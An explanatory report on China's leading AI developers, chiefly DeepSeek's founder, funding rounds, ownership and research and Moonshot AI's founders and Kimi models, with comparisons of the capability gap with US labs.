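# Chinese AI companies: their founders, owners and research leaders, and how they compare with Western labs on safety

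## Which companies lead AI development in China?

About a dozen organisations build China's strongest general-purpose AI models. Most of these models are large language models, programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known developer outside China is DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, whose R1 model alarmed US investors in January 2025. By December 2026, DeepSeek had several domestic rivals of similar strength, and the best Chinese models were some months behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to below as "Western labs". All of these developers compete to build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

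*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed seven leading Chinese developers in June 2026: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Zhipu. A longer list would also include ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and chips; and a few state-backed laboratories.

The simplest way to sort China's AI developers is by who funds them. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and MiniMax are start-ups that exist to build models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei fund their AI divisions with income from shopping, advertising, games, cloud computing and hardware, and they can offer new models to people who already use their apps. According to Remler, Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday,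 when the big companies were using cash gifts to promote their chatbots. The state-backed laboratories rely mainly on public money and prioritize research.

The start-ups are "independent" only in the sense that they are not part of a larger group. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference held in Shanghai each July, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned. It also reports that central and local governments have asked start-ups for shares, and that firms that plan to operate abroad often resist because a state shareholder is a liability there.

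| Developer | Kind | Founded | City | Founder or head | Model family | Latest model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up | 2023 | Hangzhou | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek V and R | V4.1-Flash-1017 (October) |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up | 2023 | Beijing | Yang Zhilin | Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro (out by November) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Start-up | 2019 | Beijing | Tang Jie and other Tsinghua University researchers | GLM | GLM-5.3 (out by September) |
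| MiniMax | Start-up | 2021 | Shanghai | Yan Junjie | MiniMax M | M4 (December) |
| Alibaba | Technology group | 1999 | Hangzhou | Jack Ma | Qwen | Qwen4-Max (November) |
| ByteDance | Technology group | 2012 | Beijing | Zhang Yiming | Doubao, Seed | – |
| Tencent | Technology group | 1998 | Shenzhen | Pony Ma | Hunyuan | – |
| Baidu | Technology group | 2000 | Beijing | Robin Li | ERNIE | – |
| Huawei | Technology group | 1987 | Shenzhen | Ren Zhengfei | Pangu | – |
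| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | 2020 | Shanghai | Zhou Bowen (director from 2024) | Intern | – |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed | 2018 | Beijing | Zhang Hongjiang (founding chairman) | Wu Dao, Emu | – |

The year and founder listed for each technology group are the parent company's. Later sections cover the people who run the groups' AI divisions, as well as the current models of developers with a dash in the last column.

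DeepSeek's October release is a revision of its smaller model. Its larger model, V4-Pro, dates from August 2026, according to the release list on its website (DeepSeek, 2025). Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are included here because competitors compared themselves with them. *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports DeepSeek's comparison with GLM-5.3 in September, and *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports Alibaba's comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

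### How the field took shape

Zhipu is the oldest of the four start-ups. It grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and began releasing its GLM models in March 2021, according to CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests Chinese models. MiniMax followed in Shanghai at the end of 2021. Within a year of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all had chatbots of their own, Yang Zhilin had founded Moonshot AI, and Liang Wenfeng, who ran a quantitative hedge fund, had founded DeepSeek. So many other firms joined in that the Chinese press wrote of a "war of a hundred models".

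On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model at a far lower price, and anyone could download it. A week later Nvidia, the US company whose chips most AI developers depend on, lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. Investors had assumed that only companies with enormous stocks of chips could compete.

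A year later the start-ups went public. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so, and MiniMax listed the next day. CAISI puts Zhipu's value at $7 billion on listing and $65 billion by 17 July, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026), a report for the business news service Yicai, put MiniMax's value at HK$46.7 billion (about $6 billion) on 3 December, the day the company released M4. DeepSeek, which had long relied on its founder's hedge-fund money, raised billions in outside funding.

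The models grew as the companies' valuations rose. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion. MiniMax (2026) reports that M4 has 2.74 trillion.

Few companies can pay for that, and the field has shrunk. Graylin and colleagues recall more than 100 models at the 2025 Shanghai conference and far fewer a year later. They point to weak sales at home. Chinese customers will pay for AI video but hardly at all for text and general assistants, so developers look abroad for growth.

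### Open weights, distillation and other terms

A trained model's parameters are also called its weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data stay secret. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these controls. Anyone with a copy can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

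Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that cheap, open models attract users, who adapt and improve them, and that these improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. But publishing weights is a business choice that companies can reverse. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba had not published the weights of any "Max" model before Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, according to the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

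Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which costs far less than reaching the same ability from scratch. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats the practice as a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities and a threat to national security. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique". These views can both be right, because developers everywhere distil their own large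 models into smaller ones, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In December 2026, DeepSeek published a safety framework, a set of rules for how a developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest existing ones in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It will withhold the weights of a model at the global frontier unless DeepSeek can document a margin of safety.

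Under weighted voting rights, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares, and those 20 carry ten votes each while the rest carry one. The founder owns a fifth of the equity but has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71 per cent.

An offshore holding company is registered abroad, typically in the Cayman Islands, and lets foreigners invest in a Chinese business. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in many internet industries, so founders sell shares in the foreign parent instead. The parent may own the Chinese company through subsidiaries. Where the law forbids that, the parent holds contracts that entitle it to the profits and a say in management, and investors depend on Chinese courts and regulators to honour those contracts.

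### How far behind the US are the best Chinese models?

Most recent estimates put China's AI models between four and nine months behind the most advanced models. The low figure comes from a September 2026 Mozilla report on China's open-weight models, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* on 27 November that the lag could reach nine months, citing US export controls on chips, immature Chinese alternatives and a crackdown on distillation.

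The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single capability score. On that score, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI's May 2026 estimate was close to that average, putting DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI's result deserves more weight than most because two of its nine benchmarks used problems that developers could not have trained on.

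Kimi K3 seemed to change this in July, when it came third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks, citing Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Moonshot's own results were more modest. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The British and American government institutes that tested K3's hacking skills found it well below the best US models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

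The disagreement is partly about which tests to use and partly about when to compare the models. A strong Chinese release narrows the gap until the next American one. By November the US labs had moved on to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and when Alibaba published results for Qwen4-Max on 16 benchmarks, it came first on four, by PyTorchKR's count. Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so these results probably make Qwen look stronger than it is. MiniMax's tests in December show M4 at the front of Chinese and open models on most tasks, which is a narrower claim than matching the US frontier.

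The apparent size of the gap between China and the US also depends on the unit used. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent by October. But a small difference in score can represent a lot of work. In a separate comparison of open and closed models from all countries, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in early 2026, or eight points on its scale. Eight points is only about 5 per cent of GPT-5's score of 150, and roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

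Computing power is the most obvious reason a gap persists. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders. They said Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia-class hardware, which they accessed through partners outside China. That may be starting to change, as MiniMax says it used chips from Huawei and Alibaba's chip unit to help train M4.

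Public rankings also omit models that US labs have built but not released. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that the July ranking that placed Kimi K3 third excluded Anthropic's Mythos model, which was not publicly available at the time. The gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, could therefore be larger than any of these figures, or smaller if Chinese developers are also holding back strong models.

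## Who built DeepSeek, and who controls it?

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager from southern China, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it for three years. In 2026 he accepted outside investors for the first time. They invested about 136 billion yuan ($20 billion) over two rounds and now own about a quarter of the company, but only one of them, a state fund with a tiny stake, is reported to have a vote.

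### A laboratory paid for by a hedge fund

Liang was born in 1985 in Zhanjiang, in Guangdong province, where his father taught at an elementary school. He studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and stayed for a master's degree in information and communication engineering. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026), he and two classmates began trading as students during the global financial crisis. The three later set up High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that uses mathematical models to choose its trades.

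By the end of 2016 High-Flyer was trading with neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data. These run best on graphics chips, which AI developers also use to train language models, and High-Flyer spent much of its profit on them. Its second computing cluster, built in 2021, cost about 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. When the US government barred Nvidia from selling A100s to China in autumn 2022, High-Flyer already had its chips and engineers who knew how to run them.

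In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human abilities in all areas. DeepSeek became a separate company that July, according to the registry details in DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*. Liang is its chief executive. Pei Tian is its legal representative, the person who signs for a Chinese company and is legally responsible for it.

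Liang told the Chinese business publication Waves (暗涌) in May 2023 that the venture investors he had met wanted quick products and a way to cash out. That did not suit a company that put research first, so the hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek instead. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) describes DeepSeek as funded entirely from High-Flyer's balance sheet until 2026. The Information, a US technology news site, describes the source as Liang's personal wealth, but the difference is small because Liang controls High-Flyer.

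Under this arrangement, DeepSeek did not have to sell much. It had no phone app until January 2025. It published its models' weights from the start, and in May 2024 it priced its V2 model so low that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu cut their prices within weeks. A company that needed to show revenue growth to its next investor would have found each of these choices hard to defend. But DeepSeek could spend only what one man and one fund could supply, while the cost of training a frontier model kept rising.

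### The June 2026 round

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in mid-June 2026, raising a little over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising. Liang was the largest investor, with 20 billion yuan. That was about 40 per cent of the total and came from High-Flyer's profits, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng overtakes Amodei and Brockman as AI’s richest founder*. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

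Nearly all the outsiders invested through a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which bought the DeepSeek shares with their money. The general partner in a limited partnership makes the decisions, and the other partners supply money and share in the gains. Liang owns 99 per cent of Chengli's general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce. So Tencent has a claim on part of the value of Chengli's DeepSeek shares, but Liang decides how to vote them.

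Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information, adds that the investors have no voting rights and cannot sell their stakes for five years. Reuters could not confirm this at the time. The company register has since confirmed the partnership, but the five-year ban on selling is a term in private contracts, and the evidence for it still comes from The Information's sources.

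The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, put about 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek directly and got better terms than the other investors. It has voting rights and is exempt from the lock-up, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, which also draws on The Information.

Outsiders bought 8.8 per cent of DeepSeek in the round. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported, from a July registry filing, that the partnership took 8.52 per cent and the state fund 0.28 per cent. The headline figures suggest about 15 per cent, as $7.4 billion is 14.8 per cent of $50 billion, but they include Liang's own investment. By the fullest count, the round raised 51 billion yuan, of which 20 billion came from Liang and 31 billion from outsiders.

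If 31 billion yuan buys 8.8 per cent of DeepSeek, the whole company is worth about 352 billion yuan, or $52 billion. The research firm Sacra reached almost the same figure, 350.9 billion yuan, from the July filing. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) had cited a source who put the value at about 400 billion yuan, which now looks too high.

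### The second round

DeepSeek started raising money again in mid-July, a month after the first round closed. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) gives the original target as 50 billion yuan. Strong demand led DeepSeek to increase the target twice, and it raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) at a reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (杨, 2026), which summarizes The Information's reporting, gives two other reasons for the larger sum: the price of Nvidia's best chips kept rising, and DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

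The new money is separate from the June round. It came through a different partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, formed in August, and DeepSeek issued new shares for it in November. The June partnership is still listed in the register alongside Hangzhou Chengyan. The two rounds total about 156.5 billion yuan ($23 billion), including Liang's 20 billion yuan.

DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), so the amounts come from unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the register. Tencent reportedly invested 10 billion yuan and holds 9.5653 per cent of the new partnership, which puts the whole partnership at about 104.5 billion yuan. The state fund bought more shares directly, worth roughly 1 billion yuan at the same price, bringing the total to about 105.5 billion yuan.

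DeepSeek's value is less certain. *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimate of about $86 billion, which is based on a rounder figure of 100 billion yuan raised. Yicai Global converts the reported value of 615.5 billion yuan to $91.7 billion. The new shares make up 17.4 per cent of the company and sold for 105.5 billion yuan, which implies a total value of about 605 billion yuan, or $90 billion. On any of these figures, DeepSeek's value rose by more than 60 per cent in five months.

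The table gives the shareholders after the filing of 17 November 2026, as listed in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Whose money | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en (partnership) | 49.70% | Mostly Liang's | Liang, in practice |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 25.60% | Liang's | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (partnership) | 17.27% | Second-round investors | Liang's company Chengce |
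| Hangzhou Chengli (partnership) | 7.04% | June investors | Liang's company Chengce |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The state's | The fund |

Liang directly and indirectly holds 67.42 per cent of DeepSeek, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). In June he held 81.65 per cent. He does not appear to have sold any shares, because the new shares DeepSeek issued increased its registered capital by 21.1 per cent, which is enough to dilute his stake from 81.65 to 67.42 per cent.

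Liang's share of the votes is much larger than his stake in the company. He owns about 84 per cent of Ningbo Cheng'en, and if its votes follow his, he controls 99.6 per cent of the total. The state fund has the remaining 0.4 per cent. Outside investors own 24.7 per cent of the company, but Liang would then control nearly all the votes attached to that stake.

Graylin and colleagues accurately call DeepSeek "partly state-owned", but the state's stake is small. State-backed investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, supplied about 27 per cent of the second funding round, compared with 2 per cent of the first, which gives them about 5 per cent of the company's equity across both rounds. Only the national fund's 0.39 per cent carries votes. Beijing also has ways to influence a company in Hangzhou that don't depend on owning shares.

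Investors accepted all this because they had little choice. DeepSeek vetted the list of would-be backers and turned at least one away, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, a report for the STAR Market Daily. Some investors asked for changes to the terms and were told they were not negotiable, and participants received little information about the company. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Others invested through intermediaries. One fund run by the investment firm Monolith put in about 7.5 billion yuan, with money from 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the bubble-tea chain Mixue.

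DeepSeek has hired the brokerage CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) cites a source who confirmed the appointment. 刘 reports that DeepSeek plans to file its prospectus around the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. In late September the company appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, previously a partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. Liang had earlier said he was in no hurry to list. A listing would create a public market for DeepSeek's shares, but if the reported five-year lock-up holds, the June investors could not sell until 2031. The prospectus would give outsiders their first audited account of DeepSeek's revenue, spending and computing power.

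### How DeepSeek organises its research

In a second interview with Waves, in July 2024, Liang said that DeepSeek's researchers chose their own problems and that anyone could use the company's chips for an experiment without asking permission. When an idea looked promising, managers assigned people and computing power to it. His example was multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the working memory a model needs to process and generate text. It began as one young researcher's personal interest, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent several months making it work. The technique became one of the main reasons V2 was so cheap to run.

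Liang accordingly hired mostly recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships, and people a few years out of university. He said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad. A later study by Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's paper authors had never left China to study or work.

This account comes from the man who runs the company, and it describes a laboratory of perhaps 150 people. It may describe DeepSeek less accurately now, because 东方财富网 reports that the company began hiring on a large scale after the June round. The hiring is for work on coding agents (programs that write and run software on their own), search, computing infrastructure and data for particular industries.

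DeepSeek's papers are the best guide to who does the research. Shao Zhihong was first author of the 2024 mathematics paper that introduced the training method behind R1. Dai Damai was first author of the paper that set out DeepSeek's version of the "mixture of experts" design. Guo Daya is listed first on the R1 paper. Liang, unusually for the head of a company, is its corresponding author, the person who answers to the journal for the work. An asterisk in the R1 report marks each contributor who had already left. Luo Fuli, a co-author of the V2 paper, announced in November 2025 that she had joined the phone maker Xiaomi, where she works on its MiMo models.

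### From R1 to V4

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but saves computing power by using only 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word. It can do this because it is a mixture of experts, a model that contains many small sub-networks and uses a routing step to pick a few of them each time.

To turn V3 into a reasoning model, DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, works like this:

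- The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for instance 16.
- A program scores each one, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. This method uses the group's average instead, which takes much less computing power.

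DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, without worked examples. During training, its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. But its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a small set of clearly written solutions and added further rounds of training. It released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the model.

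DeepSeek's published training costs caused some confusion. It put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. It put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 in a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or the price of the chips, and High-Flyer had spent far more than either amount on its clusters before DeepSeek existed.

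The next major version took well over a year. DeepSeek never released an R2. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips but had gone back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. DeepSeek released smaller upgrades in the meantime. V3.1, in August 2025, was a single model that could answer either at once or after step-by-step reasoning. V3.2, whose final version came out that December, reduced the computation needed for long documents. A normal language model compares each new word with every word before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 uses a small, fast component to pick out the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions and makes the full comparison only with those. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the technique.

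A preview of V4 followed in April 2026. DeepSeek planned the complete version for mid-July, and V4-Pro came out in August. The company has publicised that V4 is compatible with Huawei's chips, but running a finished model on them is much less demanding than training one, so this does not mean that DeepSeek has solved the problem it reportedly had in 2025. V4 trailed the US frontier by about eight months, whereas R1 had come close to it within weeks.

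### What Liang says he wants

Liang rarely speaks in public, so the evidence about his aims comes mainly from the two Waves interviews and a meeting with prospective investors in May 2026. In 2023 he said the work was driven by curiosity about whether human intelligence might essentially be language. In 2024 he told Waves that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would arrive within our lifetimes.

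The May meeting was private and lasted nearly four hours. A transcript leaked in July and spread quickly on Chinese social media. Feng (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that Liang repeatedly spoke of "restraint", by which he meant low profit margins and open release. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, but part of it has some support from a source who spoke to Jiang a month before the leak. The source said that Liang had repeatedly stressed AGI to investors at an online meeting in May. According to the source, Liang also said that DeepSeek wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent.

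In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek sets prices to earn only a reasonable profit. He took the same position two years earlier, in 2024, when he explained V2's price as cost plus a modest margin and said that DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war. He could easily keep to this while he funded everything himself. Now DeepSeek has investors who paid 105.5 billion yuan expecting it to be worth far more than 600 billion, and some of them care chiefly about returns. They cannot outvote him, but a disappointing share price after a listing would make it harder to raise more money or to keep staff whose pay includes shares.

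Liang's case for open release was partly commercial. He argued in 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary lead because competitors catch up, and that the lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He also thought that publishing earned respect and so attracted good researchers. He said then that DeepSeek would not close its models. The safety framework of December 2026 qualifies that promise for DeepSeek's strongest models. Liang has enough votes that he could enforce that rule against his investors' wishes, or drop it.

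## Who is behind Moonshot AI and its Kimi models?

Yang Zhilin, a language-model researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in March 2023 with three other Tsinghua University graduates. Unlike Liang Wenfeng, who kept outside investors out of DeepSeek for three years, Yang raised outside money from the start and used it to win users for a chatbot, Kimi. Moonshot began to publish the weights of its main models after DeepSeek's R1 overshadowed Kimi. By October 2026, investors reportedly valued the company at about $50 billion.

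### The founders

Yang was born in 1992 in Shantou, in Guangdong province. He entered Tsinghua in 2011 to study thermodynamics, but switched to computer science after a programmer in a Haruki Murakami novel made him want to write code, according to Caixin Global (2026). At Tsinghua he joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later co-founded Zhipu, now one of Moonshot's main rivals. He also played drums in a rock band called Splay. Moonshot's Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after his favourite Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is his English nickname.

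Yang finished his doctorate in four years and interned at Google Brain and Meta's AI research group. His two best-known papers both came out in 2019. Transformer-XL let a model carry information over from one passage to the next, whereas earlier models started afresh with each one. XLNet trained a model to predict words in many different orders, so it learned from the text on both sides of a word. The Wire China (2025) reports that Apple tried to hire him. His doctoral adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, recalled Yang saying he would always regret not doing a start-up.

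Yang's first company was Recurrent AI, which raised nearly $100 million and helped Huawei build its Pangu language model in 2021. He and a co-founder, Zhang Yutao, left in early 2023 to create Moonshot, and Recurrent AI received a stake in the new company. Five of Recurrent AI's investors later filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that the two men had started raising money for Moonshot before they had the necessary waivers. Negotiations over equity were still under way in September 2026, according to Caixin Global.

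Yang is Moonshot's chief executive. The other founders and the president have these roles:

- **Zhang Yutao** is chief technology officer. He also studied under Tang Jie, and he was a core developer of AMiner, Tsinghua's search engine for academic research, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026).
- **Zhou Xinyu**, who played guitar in Splay, is head of algorithms. A separate profile by Tech Buzz China (2026) put his stake at 10 per cent in June 2026.
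- **Wu Yuxin** joined Yang and Zhou in answering the public's questions about Kimi in November 2025. His formal title is unclear.
- **Zhang Yutong**, who is not one of the founders, is president and often speaks for the company abroad.

### From a popular chatbot to open models

Moonshot's first selling point was the amount of text its chatbot, Kimi, could handle at once, known as the context window. Kimi launched in October 2023 with room for 200,000 Chinese characters, enough for a long novel. In March 2024 Moonshot raised the limit to 2 million. So many people tried the new version that the service went down for two days. By November 2024 Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users.

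Chatbots from larger companies then overtook Kimi. ByteDance and Tencent could advertise theirs to people who already used their other apps, and DeepSeek's app drew millions of users in early 2025 with hardly any advertising. The tracking site aicpb ranked Kimi third among Chinese chatbots by monthly users in August 2024 and seventh in June 2025. Its user numbers may have fallen less than its rank, since The Wire China cites an aicpb count of 50 million users worldwide in August 2025. But that count may not be comparable with Moonshot's own earlier figure.

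Moonshot released a reasoning model, K1.5, on 20 January 2025 and said it matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day, and R1 got nearly all the attention. Moonshot then cut its advertising, dropped the K1 line and put its resources into a larger model, K2.

K2 came out in July 2025 with open weights and 1 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot's engineers told The Wire China that it relied heavily on DeepSeek's model. Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher who studies Chinese technology, explained Moonshot's move to open weights as imitation, since once a leading company has published its models, following it is safer than not. Moonshot's founders gave a different reason in November 2025, saying that the pursuit of AGI should unite people.

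Moonshot also made its own contributions to K2, most of which saved computing power. One was its work on Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text). Moonshot and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as the standard optimiser to reach the same result. Zhang Yutong told the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that Moonshot could not afford simply to add computing power, and that this had pushed it towards basic research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026).

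Upgrades followed every few months. K2 Thinking, a reasoning version, led the open-weight models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis (2025) in November 2025. K2.5 added images and video in January 2026. In April, K2.6 tied with a Xiaomi model as the best open-weight model, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). US companies also began to build on Kimi, including the coding company Cursor, which based its Composer 2 model on K2.5.

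### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and a context window of 1 million tokens (words or parts of words). Like DeepSeek's models, it is a mixture of experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes two other design changes:

- **Kimi Delta Attention** reduces the cost of long documents in a different way from DeepSeek's V3.2. In most of its layers, K3 keeps a running memory of fixed size and updates it with each new token, so the cost of those layers grows only in proportion to a document's length.
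- **Attention Residuals** concern the model's depth. A normal model adds up the outputs of all its earlier layers and passes on the total. K3 learns how much weight to give to different groups of earlier layers.

Moonshot says these changes, along with better data and training methods, let K3 use computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. No outside group has the training data needed to check that figure.

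Moonshot acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models above it on the Intelligence Index. K3 scored 57, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had the top score in late April, so K3 was about three months behind the US frontier on this index.

K3 did best on office work. It came first, with 53 per cent, on AutomationBench-AA, which tests whether a model can operate business software. It came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a set of long assignments that Artificial Analysis keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on professional tasks, K3 had an Elo rating of 1,668, against 1,760 for Fable 5 and 1,190 for K2.6. By the usual Elo formula, K3's work would beat Fable 5's in about 37 per cent of comparisons and K2.6's in about 94 per cent.

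On a test of factual knowledge, K3 answered more questions correctly than K2.6, 46 per cent against 33 per cent, but declined to answer much less often. Its "hallucination rate" was 51 per cent, up from K2.6's 39 per cent. That rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only slightly, from about 26 per cent to 28 per cent.

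K3 also led its Chinese competitors on Epoch AI's capability score. *Reasoning is topologically simple*, a November 2026 paper on how models reason, lists K3 at 157.4, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 155.6 and the August version of DeepSeek V4-Pro at 155.3. These leads are small, but K3 was the oldest of the three models.

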